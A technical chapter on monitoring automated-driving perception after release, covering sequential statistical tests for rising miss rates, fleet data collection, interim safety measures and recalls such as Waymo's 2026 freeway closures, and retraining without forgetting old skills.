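Testing all the data collected so far, instead of each week's data separately, slows the growth in false alarms but doesn't stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a standard test that had a 10 per cent false alarm rate for a single look. When they repeated the test as data arrived, the rate quickly passed 10 per cent. Dividing the permitted error among the looks restores the guarantee but makes the test much weaker.

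Their alternative uses a *confidence sequence*, a set of bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. From labelled data before release, engineers compute an upper bound $U$ on the model's old error. As labelled field data arrive, they keep updating a lower bound $L_t$ on its error in use. They raise an alarm when

$$L_t > U + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase they are willing to tolerate. The probability that a harmless shift ever causes an alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often anyone looks. Labels may arrive late, which suits auto-labelling.

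The type of bound matters greatly when errors are rare. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, gives the same margin however rare the errors are. For 3,000 checked encounters, that margin is about 2.5 percentage points, 25 times the new design's miss rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds which adapt to the spread of the data are much tighter.

### Betting on the miss rate

Many sequential tests can be interpreted as bets. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the system is fine, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to get richer, and the probability that the money ever reaches $c$ units is at most $1/c$. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever going off if the system is fine.

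For the new design, the claim is a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and the gambler bets on a rate of 1 in 1,000. Each checked encounter multiplies the gambler's money by the probability of the result at the gambler's rate, divided by its probability at the claimed rate. A miss multiplies the money by 10. A detection multiplies it by $0.999/0.9999$, or about 0.9991, so the money shrinks slowly when there are no misses. After $n$ encounters with $k$ misses, the gambler has about $10^k \times 0.9991^n$ units.

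| Misses so far | The alarm goes off if they all occur within |
|---|---|
| 1 | No alarm |
| 2 | 1,790 encounters |
| 3 | 4,340 encounters |
| 4 | 6,900 encounters |

If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the alarm is raised after about 3,000 encounters on average. An analyst may look at the total after each one. With 300 car designs on the road, a 5 per cent limit on the chance of a false alarm for each design gives at most about 15 false alarms on average over the life of the monitoring programme. The fixed test in the monitoring plan would give about 15 every three months.

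This version works because each encounter has only two possible results. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a more general bet, a *conformal test martingale*. The software gives each new example a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's error, and computes the share of reference examples that are at least as strange. If nothing has changed, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A run of small values means that strange examples are becoming common, and a gambler who bets on small values makes money. For instance, if a share of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45, 13 such results in a row turn one unit into more than 100.

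An ordinary test of this kind reacts to any change, including harmless ones. WATCH runs a second bet on the inputs alone. When that bet shows that the inputs have changed, WATCH reweights the reference examples to match the new mix. If the main bet still grows afterwards, the change was too extreme to correct by reweighting, as it would be for a car design with no counterpart in the old data. If the main bet grows while the inputs look the same, the correct labels have probably changed, as with the reopened bus lanes.

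Prinster and colleagues detected harmful changes more than three times faster than the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same limit on false alarms, on three tabular datasets that included medical spending and bicycle rentals. On the spending data, the average delay was about 116 examples instead of 537. They later added a condition missing from their theory, but the experimental results remain valid. No one has shown that the advantage carries over to misses as rare as 1 in 1,000, and the main bet still needs labels.

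A test that has run for a long time can become slow to react. Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since monitoring began, so if the error rate doubles after two steady years, the average has risen by only a fifth six months later. The gambler's money also shrinks while the error rate is steady, and it has to recover before the test can raise an alarm. Starting a new test at regular intervals helps, but it replaces the lifetime guarantee with a minimum average time between false alarms. Starting a new test for each car design on the day of its launch suits this problem better.

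*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* adds that such a method detects larger increases in error sooner. If the system misses a design one time in ten, the problem would be obvious after a few dozen checked encounters, while a miss rate near the threshold may take many thousands to detect.

### What the fleet does not record

A vehicle can't upload everything. If a short compressed clip takes up 5 megabytes, the fleet's 20 million daily encounters would produce 100 terabytes a day, or one gigabyte per car. The 3,000 clips with the new design total only 15 gigabytes, so a manufacturer can send the search to the vehicles and have each one upload only the scenes that match. The search then has to run on a small computer alongside the driving software.

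Selective recording leaves out misses that set off no trigger. Suppose the on-board triggers record half of the fleet's 220 daily misses. The other 110 are scattered among 20 million encounters, so a random sample would need about 550,000 clips for a 95 per cent chance of containing one. Auto-labelling could process that many clips, but people alone could not. A small random stream of clips is still worth keeping, because it is the only data that triggers did not select.

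The overlap between two triggers that work in different ways gives a rough estimate of how many misses both failed to catch. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many turn up in a second. Suppose disagreement between sensors reveals 60 misses, broken tracks reveal 50, and 30 appear in both lists. If the triggers are independent, the total is about $60 \times 50 / 30 = 100$. The two lists contain 80 different misses, so neither trigger caught about 20. If the triggers fail in the same conditions, such as heavy rain, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

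Labelling models can have the same weaknesses as the detector they check, because engineers often train both on the same recordings, which contain no examples of designs launched afterwards. If the detector misses 1 in 1,000 cars of a new design, and the labelling model also misses 19 of every 20 of those, the measured miss rate is 1 in 20,000, which appears to meet the threshold of 1 in 10,000. Using later frames from the recording reduces this risk, and so does using a sensor that customers' cars lack, such as lidar on a few test vehicles. The human check on a random sample remains the main safeguard, but people who start from the model's boxes are likely to accept them, so annotators should label that sample from the raw recording.

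Privacy rules restrict the data further. Street recordings contain faces and number plates, and looking up a plate connects a recording to a person. The vehicle can reduce the problem by reading the plate, keeping only the car's model and year, and deleting the rest. Blurring faces protects pedestrians but changes the pixels, so engineers who run a detector on the blurred recording may get a different result from the one on the road. Some owners will refuse to share recordings. If refusals are common in one country, the fleet's estimates will provide little information about car designs sold mainly there.

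## Responding when performance has dropped

An alarm in the monitoring plan shows that a measured quantity has crossed its threshold, but not why. The cause may be a weakness in the detector, a dirty camera, a bad update or a wrong label. In the running example, the head of perception testing has two working days to open an investigation and usually has to begin it with only a few misses on record.

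### From the alarm to the cause

Labels are the quickest thing to check. If the labelling model reported the misses, a person can watch three or four recordings in a few minutes. The labelling model in the example wrongly reports a miss in 1 of 10,000 encounters, which is the plan's threshold. Labelling errors alone could therefore bring the reported miss rate for a car design up to the threshold, even if the system always detects that design.

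A scratched or misaligned camera also misses familiar cars, so a sensor fault is unlikely if three misses come from three vehicles that detect familiar cars normally. The exception is a bad production batch, so engineers should also compare the vehicles' build dates.

To check for a software fault, engineers should first run the stored recordings through the current software version and confirm that it misses the cars again, since compression can change the result. They can then run the recordings through the previous version. If it detects the cars, the latest update caused the problem, and the company can go back to the old version at once. If it also misses them, the weakness predates the update.

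The next step is to find the affected slice, but three misses are too few to identify it. In the fourth month after the launch, the fleet encounters the new design about 36,000 times and misses it about 36 times. Suppose 27 of these misses happen at night, although only a quarter of the encounters do. The miss rate is then 3 in 1,000 at night and 1 in 3,000 by day. Limiting the system to daylight would remove three quarters of the misses, but the daytime rate would still be more than three times the threshold.

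The affected slice can also be wider than the alarm suggests. If the system misses a vehicle because it has a closed rear end without a window, it may also miss older vehicles with the same feature, and engineers should search for those too.

### How much harm to expect

The urgency depends on the number of crashes to expect before a permanent fix is ready:

$$N = n \times m \times c,$$

where $n$ is the number of encounters in that period, $m$ is the miss rate and $c$ is the share of misses that end in a crash. In the six months after the third month, the fleet encounters the new design about 380,000 times and misses it 380 times. If 1 miss in 1,000 ends in a crash, as assumed earlier, the expected number of crashes is 0.4. Over the same six months, misses of familiar cars would cause about 36.

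The number of crashes depends heavily on $c$. If nobody is watching the road and 1 miss in 20 ends in a crash, the same 380 misses cause 19 crashes. The same miss rate may therefore justify waiting a few months with a driver assistance system but acting immediately with a driverless vehicle.

Severity needs its own estimate, because a miss on a motorway is far more dangerous than one in slow city traffic. The risk to people in vehicles of the new design is also worth assessing separately, even if they account for a small share of all crashes.

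### Choosing an interim measure

An interim measure reduces the risk until a permanent fix is ready. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Measure | Time to take effect | Cost and side effects | Driverless taxi fleet | Privately owned cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower ODD | Hours to days | Lost trips, and no help against a hazard found on every road | The operator changes where and when it drives | The manufacturer sends an update, and owners lose the feature in some conditions |
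| Lower speed | Hours to days | Longer trips, and faster traffic comes up from behind | The operator sets a limit | The manufacturer caps the speed at which the system works, but drivers can still go faster themselves |
| Larger following distance | Hours to days | Other drivers cut in, and it does not help with a stationary queue | The operator changes a setting | The manufacturer removes the shortest setting |
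| Feature switched off | Minutes to days | Everything useful about the feature goes too | The operator parks the cars and the service stops | The manufacturer sends an update, or each driver switches it off |
| Warning to drivers | Days to weeks | Cheap, but many drivers overlook or forget it | The operator has only its remote staff to warn | The manufacturer writes to owners or shows a message in the car |
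| Software patch | Weeks to months | Testing takes effort, and the patch may bring new errors | The operator installs it on every car | The manufacturer sends it, but some owners install it late or never |
| Recall | Weeks for the formal steps | Paperwork and publicity | The operator files it and applies the remedy itself | The manufacturer files it and notifies owners |

In the United States, a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect, with a commitment to remedy it. Unlike the other measures, a recall does not make any car safer by itself. The remedy may come before or after the notice.

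Switching off automatic emergency braking as a precaution is usually a mistake. In the IIHS data, cars with front crash prevention had about half as many rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles. A manufacturer that disabled the feature because it misses 1 in 1,000 cars of one design would lose its help with the other 999 and with every car of a familiar design. The case for disabling a system that steers and brakes continuously is stronger, because drivers come to rely on it, which makes its misses dangerous.

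Lowering the vehicle's speed helps when the system detects a car late, as the earlier stopping distances showed, but not when the system never detects the car.

A narrower ODD works well when the hazard is tied to a place or a condition. In spring 2026, Waymo's cars could slow down but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no permanent remedy, so it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. NHTSA noted that every affected car had these changes by 20 April. Limits on place or weather could not exclude a new car design, which appears wherever people drive it.

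Who owns the vehicles matters as much as the choice of measure. A taxi operator can change its whole fleet overnight. A manufacturer of private cars can usually send an over-the-air update (new software delivered wirelessly), but it depends on the owners to install it. If a tenth of the 100,000 owners in the example never install the fix, their cars will still miss the new design twice a day five years after its launch.

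### Who needs to know, and when to look again

Drivers should be told first, or the remote staff who assist driverless vehicles, because they can reduce the harm. A specific warning such as "The system may not detect this model at night" is more useful than a reminder to stay attentive, which is already in the manual. The owners of the release assumption and the safety case also need to know, because other claims may rest on the same assumption. Authorities must be told within legal deadlines. The new design's manufacturer should be told too, since it could lend a car for testing.

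Every interim measure needs a review date, or it will either lapse unnoticed or stay for years. The date should allow enough time to collect the evidence. By the rule of three, it takes 30,000 encounters without a miss to show that a corrected system's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000. In the fourth month, the fleet meets that many cars of the new design in about 25 days. But the review should not require a perfect record, because even a system with the familiar miss rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one miss in those encounters.

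An interim measure can also cut off the evidence needed to lift it. If the manufacturer limits the system to daylight, the fleet collects no results at night. The manufacturer then has to run the corrected model in the background, without control of the car, or send out test drivers.

### Thresholds agreed before release

The company set both the threshold of 1 in 10,000 and the two-day limit before launch. Once the data arrive, it will know more, but it will also have paying customers and a team that is proud of its detector, and somebody can always blame three misses on bad luck. A limit chosen after the fact also loses its statistical meaning, and a team that sets it just above whatever it has measured will never get an alarm.

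Agreed thresholds also let an engineer on weekend duty act without calling a meeting. BMW's team for minimal risk manoeuvres already works this way.

There are serious arguments against fixed thresholds. They cover only the problems that somebody foresaw. A single number ignores severity, so a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is treated the same in a car park as on a motorway. A limit on the number of events becomes stricter as the fleet grows, even if the cars drive no worse. People also learn to treat a limit as permission for any number of misses below it, or to define a "miss" more narrowly when the count approaches it. An automatic response can do harm, as with emergency braking.

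These objections are good reasons not to base the decision on a number alone, but they don't justify deciding nothing in advance. A sensible compromise is to treat the threshold as the latest point for acting. Anyone responsible may act sooner, on a single alarming recording if necessary. Acting later, or doing less than planned, should require a written reason and approval from someone whose budget does not depend on the feature. If the company revises a threshold, the new value should apply only to data collected afterwards.

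### Waymo's freeway closures in 2026

Waymo went through most of these steps publicly in 2026, after its driverless taxis repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for road works. Road works, unlike new car designs, have long been part of driving, but each site has its own arrangement of signs and cones.

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign and into planned road works, and five more such events occurred on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began its review the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. The dates come from the company's filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

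The first restrictions did not solve the problem. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active roadworks. The committee met the following day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June. On 8 June, the Board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, which was every vehicle with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver.

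Waymo outlined a remedy in the filing that NHTSA received on 17 June and gave the details in the amended version of 2 July. The new software was better at recognising freeway construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one. It began updating cars on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June. Waymo owned every car, so there were no other owners to notify.

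Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company's recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, writes that three cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, but these may well be the three incidents that the documents date to 9 November.

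Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed 18 May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on city streets, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026).

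On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. It still had no permanent fix when Rivers reported on it on 30 November, so Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. The other concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this problem on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

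### Perception, maps or planning

Waymo attributed the spring events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first is a planning error and the second a perception error. Waymo left the form's cause field blank.

The Phoenix events look most like a perception failure, since the cars did not recognise the closure signs. But the works were planned, so up-to-date map information could have kept the cars away even if they had not read the signs. Waymo's decision to improve how it identifies planned closures suggests that it saw a gap there too. Either explanation is consistent with the filing on the Bay Area events. The cause was clearer in the flood recall, because the car had already detected the water before the error occurred.

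Engineers with the recordings can distinguish between the explanations by marking the closed lane by hand and replaying the scene. If the planning software still steers into the lane, improving perception alone will not fix the problem.

### Noticing the problem, and knowing that it is gone

Waymo reacted within a day to the five events in April and the seven in May. The first event was on 11 April, but the committee's review of it began nine days later, by which time five more had occurred. The thirteen events fell on only three dates. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same site, so blocking a stretch of road for the whole fleet as soon as one car enters a closure would probably have prevented several of them.

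Waymo responded more slowly in the autumn. Eight incidents occurred from 1 October to 6 November, and the nationwide pause came only after California's order. Had Waymo agreed in June to stop freeway rides after, say, three entries on separate days, it might have stopped them in October. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", as Potter reports, while the regulator called them recurring. Deciding which description fits requires an incident rate, which depends on how many closures the cars handled correctly.

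A taxi driving into a lane closed for construction is also much easier to notice than a failure to detect a car, because police and road workers see it and some people film it. If such events can continue for weeks, a rise in the miss rate for one car design could continue for far longer.

The summer shows how hard it is to confirm that a remedy works. Suppose no car entered a closure between 25 June and 1 October, which would fit the dates in the recall documents. In the spring, incidents had occurred on three of 38 days. At that rate, there would have been incidents on about eight of the 98 summer days, and the chance of none would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Anyone doing this calculation in September would have concluded that the update had worked, but eleven more incidents followed. The update may have worked for only some kinds of closure, or the cars may have driven more on freeways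 or met different road works.

A period without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked, unless the cars met the same situations as before. A better check is to stage closures with layouts that the engineers who wrote the fix have not seen. If the cars enter none of 300 varied closures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1 in 100 with about 95% confidence. California's condition for reopening the freeways is broadly similar. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

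Waymo's school-bus recall raised the same question. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo said that some of its cars had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All the recalled cars already had new software when Waymo filed the report in December 2025. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining similar incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026. In November 2026, about eleven months after the recall, NHTSA opened a query into whether the update had worked, since most of the violations came after it, according to Claims Journal.

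### Smoke

Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, issued a software recall in July 2026 because smoke might confuse its vehicles (Campbell, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*, 2026). NHTSA had recently called on companies to improve how their automated vehicles respond in emergencies.

Dense smoke, like fog, weakens the sensor data on every object at once, so a vehicle that monitors its own sensors could notice the problem within seconds. At a lane closure the data is clear, and nothing in it shows that the car should not be there. Even for smoke, the company may face a long delay, because few of its vehicles pass a fire on any given day.

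A remedy for smoke is also easier to test, at least in part. A team can fill a track with artificial smoke at any density, as often as it likes, and measure how far away the vehicle detects a parked car. Success there would not show that the vehicle behaves well at a real fire, where it also has to deal with hoses, fire engines and people in the road.

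## Collecting new data, retraining and releasing an update

Retraining is usually the lasting remedy for a weak detector. Engineers choose scenes, label them, train a new version, test it, release it and monitor it on the road, where the next alarm may start the cycle again. An update can add errors, because a neural network uses the same parameters for almost everything it has learned. If an update improves detection of a rare car design, a small loss on familiar cars can cancel the whole gain.

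### Why the car does not learn by itself

In 2020, Willers and colleagues preferred training the network offline to letting it learn in the car. In their scheme, the car picks out useful data and sends it to a data centre. Engineers train and validate a new version there, and it reaches the car through an over-the-air update or a workshop visit. Learning in the car could start sooner, because a car meets the new design weeks before any engineer sees a recording of it. But it would mean constantly validating a changing network, on a small computer and with little or no supervision.

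Supervision here means correct labels, and the lack of them is probably the harder problem. A car that misses the new design records an empty lane, so a network that learned from its own output would become more likely to miss the design again. Learning in each car would also turn 100,000 identical networks into 100,000 different ones, and the test drives before release would then be evidence about a network that no customer still had.

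Adaptation in the car makes more sense for changes that happen too quickly for any update and affect every image, such as nightfall or rain. *Continual Adaptation* (2025) describes a detector that adjusts a small add-on module to its surroundings. In a rainy night scene, the detector identified a bus that an earlier adaptive method had labelled a car. One scene is weak evidence, and mistaking a bus for a car is a less serious error than missing it.

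### Pipelines that companies and researchers have described

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the company updates a fleet that drives millions of miles a week. Automated systems, riders and local communities point out problems. Waymo extracts the relevant recordings, auto-labelling software sorts them, and engineers retrain the models, test them in simulation and submit them to a safety review. The process uses exabytes of data (one exabyte is a million terabytes). A program called the Critic reviews the miles driven on roads and tens of billions of simulated miles.

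According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large model. Waymo argues that without a good Critic, the driving software would risk "grading its own homework", but a gap in the shared model's training data could affect all three, so that the car misses an unfamiliar vehicle, the simulator draws it badly and the Critic finds nothing wrong. Reports from riders and residents are valuable, even if there are few of them, because they come from outside the model.

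Tesla's pipeline relies on its customers' cars. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla was aiming for 10 billion miles of supervised driving as its threshold for safe unsupervised driving. A target in miles doesn't measure how often any particular kind of vehicle appears in the recordings.

Researchers have published more details, but their work is on a much smaller scale. *AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) uses models that process images and language to automate most of the cycle. It finds objects that a detector cannot yet recognize, retrieves similar images, labels them, retrains the detector and then checks it on varied scenes. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) presents an open-source pipeline that covers every step from data acquisition to deployment, and notes that people still had to review all of AIDE's predictions for new kinds of objects.

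### Choosing and labelling the scenes

Carmakers used to record everything and sort it later, which produced many ordinary scenes and few rare ones. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) describes a newer approach in which gaps in the dataset determine what the vehicles record next. Suppose engineers in the running example want 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night-time encounters with the new design. In the fourth month after the launch, the fleet encounters it about 27,000 times by day and 9,000 times at night. The daytime quota therefore fills in about six days, after which the vehicles can stop sending daytime scenes, while the night-time quota takes about 17 days.

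The on-board flags and later searches supply the candidate data, and auto-labelling supplies most of the labels. In *DriveFoundry* (2026), people's verified corrections improve the labelling model as well as the training data, so one correction can prevent similar errors in later scenes. *SAM 3* (2025), a paper on a general model for outlining objects in images and video, also uses AI verifiers to check proposed labels, which roughly doubled labelling speed and let people focus on the hardest cases. But a verifier may not recognise a design launched after it was trained, so people should check a good share of the new design's labels.

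The labels have to cover every object in a scene that the detector is meant to detect. In training, a detector treats anything without a label as background, so a retrieved image in which only the new object is labeled trains it to ignore the others. When Liang and colleagues retrained a detector without automatic labels for the kinds of objects it could already detect, its average precision on those kinds was 1.58 out of 100, compared with 26.6 when they included such labels.

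Engineers must also decide how often to use the new scenes in training. If the 10,000 new encounters join 10 million old ones, only one training sample in a thousand shows the new design. Raising that to one in 20 requires drawing each new scene about 50 times as often as an old one. The supplement to *AIDE* reports trouble with uniform sampling when the researchers added 10 to 30 human-labelled images to a large set of automatically labelled ones. Repeating the new scenes too often, however, may lead the network to memorise the particular cars and streets in them.

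### Adding synthetic views

Synthetic images can fill gaps in the recordings, such as the new design in snow a month after a summer launch. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveDreamer-RSI*, tested how much the choice of images matters. In each of three rounds, they found the 75 scenes on which a camera detector did worst. An AI agent then edited similar training scenes by changing the weather or inserting objects from the classes the detector handled worst. A video generator turned each edited image into a short clip, and the detector trained on the real data and all the clips generated so far.

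| Training data | Synthetic frames per real frame | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings only | 0 | 39.8 |
| Synthetic copies of the whole training set | 0.94 | 41.9 |
| Targeted clips, first round | 0.17 | 44.2 |
| Targeted clips, three rounds | 0.48 | 46.0 |

Targeted clips gave about three times the gain of copying the whole set, with half as many synthetic frames. Copying made the detector worse at finding bicycles, which are rare in the data.

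Synthetic images can have labels for objects that aren't in them, which rarely happens with real images. Yao and colleagues compared their agent with a simpler version that planned all its edits in advance and got no feedback. Of 1,248 attempts to insert an object, the simpler version accepted 117 in which no pixel had changed, and each of these added a label for a missing object. In the full method, a second model finds the object after the first has drawn it and fits the bounding box to its actual pixels.

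The gain on unseen roads may be smaller than six points, because they chose the weak scenes from the same validation data that they used for the final scores. The edited scenes came only from the training data, so no validation image leaked directly into training, but the method targeted weaknesses found in the validation data.

*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) recommends strictly controlling synthetic data and using it mainly to fill in rare cases and make models more robust. The new design is such a case, and engineers could render the carmaker's press images into old night-time recordings. How well this works depends on realism. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waabi, a developer of self-driving vehicles, gives its simulator a realism score of 99.7 per cent, using its own method of comparing how a vehicle drives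 in simulation and in reality. A score averaged over driving behaviour could stay that high even if the simulator drew one car model badly.

### Fine-tuning, training afresh and forgetting

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train the released model on new data. It takes far less computation than training from scratch on all the data, but it can cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. Each training step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the current samples. If those samples include no hatchbacks at night, for example, training does nothing to preserve the model's ability to detect them.

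*Detection of Autonomous Shuttles in Urban Traffic Images Using Adaptive Residual Context* (2026) covers teaching a detector in fixed traffic cameras to recognise a new kind of vehicle. It sorts the countermeasures against forgetting into families. Regularisation methods limit changes to the parameters that mattered most for old tasks. Rehearsal, or *replay*, mixes stored old samples into the new training data. Architectural methods change the structure of the network, for example by adding new modules to a frozen one. *Distillation* uses the old model as a teacher and penalises the new one when its output on the training images differs from the teacher's.

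Most studies of forgetting in detectors add new classes, such as a delivery pod, to images that are otherwise alike. With a new car design, the class stays the same but its appearance changes. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) studies this case in thermal images of drones and names differences in object size between datasets as a main cause of forgetting. If the same is true of road vehicles, a new design of unusual size would be the riskiest to add. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that replay and similar measures are not yet standard for detectors that adapt to new surroundings.

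In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested the measures on two path-planning programs, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. They took a version they treated as already in service and trained it further on seven groups of recorded scenes, one after another. They then compared the result with the starting version in simulated drives, using a score where higher is better.

| Training method | PlanTF | Diffusion Planner |
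|---|---|---|
| Version in service | 0.528 | 0.823 |
| Fine-tuning of all parameters | 0.258 | 0.538 |
| Small added modules, rest frozen | 0.378 | 0.318 |
| Added modules with replay | 0.454 | 0.828 |
| Added modules, with updates steered away from what earlier groups use | 0.406 | 0.832 |

Replay stored only 512 samples from each finished group and prevented nearly all the damage to Diffusion Planner. Without replay, most of the damage came from training on one group, which the dataset labels "stationary". When another group followed it, training on that group largely undid the damage. A company that released the model right after the "stationary" group would have shipped its worst version.

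None of these methods measurably beat the version in service. On a panel more than ten times as large, with 630 scenarios, every final version scored below it, including Diffusion Planner with replay (0.820 against 0.851). Training on all the groups mixed together recovered much of the loss but still gave no improvement. The scenes were old recordings sorted into groups, so they contained no real change over time, and planning software may forget differently from a detector. The results still support comparing every update with the version it replaces, because comparing it only with the previous training step would have hidden much of the loss.

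Training afresh on old and new data together avoids the problem of order, but it still changes many individual decisions. *Negative flips* are samples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines their rate over $N$ samples as

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left(\hat{y}^{\text{new}}_i \neq y_i,\ \hat{y}^{\text{old}}_i = y_i\right).$$

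*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found many negative flips even when a model's overall accuracy had improved and its training data still included all the old samples. To reduce these flips, it proposes blending the parameters of the old and new models. Some flips come from chance alone. In the experiment by Li, Mao and colleagues, two PlanTF runs with different random seeds had different pass/fail results on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios.

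Fine-tuning with replay makes sense for urgent fixes, and retraining from scratch makes sense once or twice a year. Both kinds of update need the same comparison with the version in service.

### When a better detector is no better

Five years after the launch, the fleet of 100,000 cars misses the new design 20 times a day and familiar cars 200 times. Suppose an update cuts the miss rate for the new design from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, which almost eliminates the 20 misses. If it also raises misses of familiar cars by 10 per cent, from 200 to 220, the fleet still misses about 220 cars a day and the overall miss rate remains 1.1 per 100,000.

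More generally, let $q$ be the share of the new design and $r$ the ratio of its miss rate to that of familiar cars. An update that brings the new design down to the familiar rate breaks even when misses of familiar cars rise by the fraction

$$\delta^* = \frac{q\,(r-1)}{1-q}.$$

With $q = 0.001$ and $r = 100$, this is 9.9 per cent. The release test must therefore detect a rise as small as 1.0 to 1.1 misses per 100,000 familiar cars.

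Testing each version on its own random sample would take about 130 million encounters per version, for a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise. Running both versions on the same recordings takes far fewer. Let $f_-$ be the rate at which the new version misses a car that the old one detected, and $f_+$ the rate at which it detects a car that the old one missed. The change in the miss rate is $f_- - f_+$, and the test needs about

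$$n \approx 6.2\,\frac{f_- + f_+}{(f_- - f_+)^2}$$

encounters. If the update fixes a fifth of the old misses and adds enough new ones for a net rise of 10 per cent, $f_+$ is 0.2 and $f_-$ is 0.3 per 100,000, and $n$ is about 31 million. The fleet has that many encounters in a day and a half.

Recordings in which the versions agree don't affect the result, so nobody has to label them. If the versions disagree in 1 of 10,000 encounters, including false detections, people have to check about 3,100 clips, which takes about 50 hours at a minute per clip.

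The table assumes that the update fixes a fifth of the old misses of familiar cars.

| Share of the new design | Break-even rise in misses of familiar cars | Encounters the paired test needs | Time for the fleet to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (average in the first year) | 1% | 2.5 billion | 4 months |
| 0.1% | 10% | 31 million | 1.5 days |
| 1% | 100% | about 1 million | 1 hour |

In the first year, almost any loss in detecting familiar cars outweighs the gain in detecting the new design, and the manufacturer can hardly measure a loss that small. Instead of retraining the released detector, the manufacturer can leave it unchanged and run a small extra detector for the new design alongside it. If the vehicle brakes for anything either detector finds, the extra one cannot cause new misses of familiar cars. However, it uses some of the computer's capacity and can add false alarms.

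A tie in total misses does not settle whether to release an update. People in cars of the new design would face a hundredth of their former risk of being missed, while the risk for everyone else would rise by 10 per cent. The new misses may also be more dangerous than the ones they replace. That 10 per cent rise could mean that the miss rate doubled in the tenth of encounters that take place in heavy rain. Engineers should run the paired test on the important slices as well as the total, and watch every clip in which the new version misses a car that was close to a collision.

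An average improvement can also hide losses elsewhere. In 6 of the 12 PlanTF runs, the planned paths came closer on average to those of the human drivers, but the score in simulated drives fell in all 12. The final versions failed 146 scenarios that the version in service had passed, and passed only 56 that it had failed. Small tests can also miss changes in performance. With a test of 56 scenarios in the same experiment, Li, Mao and colleagues could reliably detect only changes of about 0.17 or more in PlanTF's score.

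### Keeping the test data fresh

As with the date-split test, a test set loses its value when developers use it repeatedly. Luck alone can make one version look much better than the others. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on the 7.3 million encounters from the test year, and every version has a true miss rate of 1 in 100,000. Each should miss about 73 cars, give or take 9. If the versions' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would miss about 57 on average and appear more than a fifth better than the others. Real versions share many misses, so the effect is smaller, but an apparent gain of 10 per cent can easily be chance.

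A fleet solves much of this problem because it supplies new recordings every day. The manufacturer can keep three collections:

- A development set, which engineers may use as often as they like.
- A sealed set of recent random encounters for the final test of one release. Afterwards it joins the development set, and the next release gets a new one.
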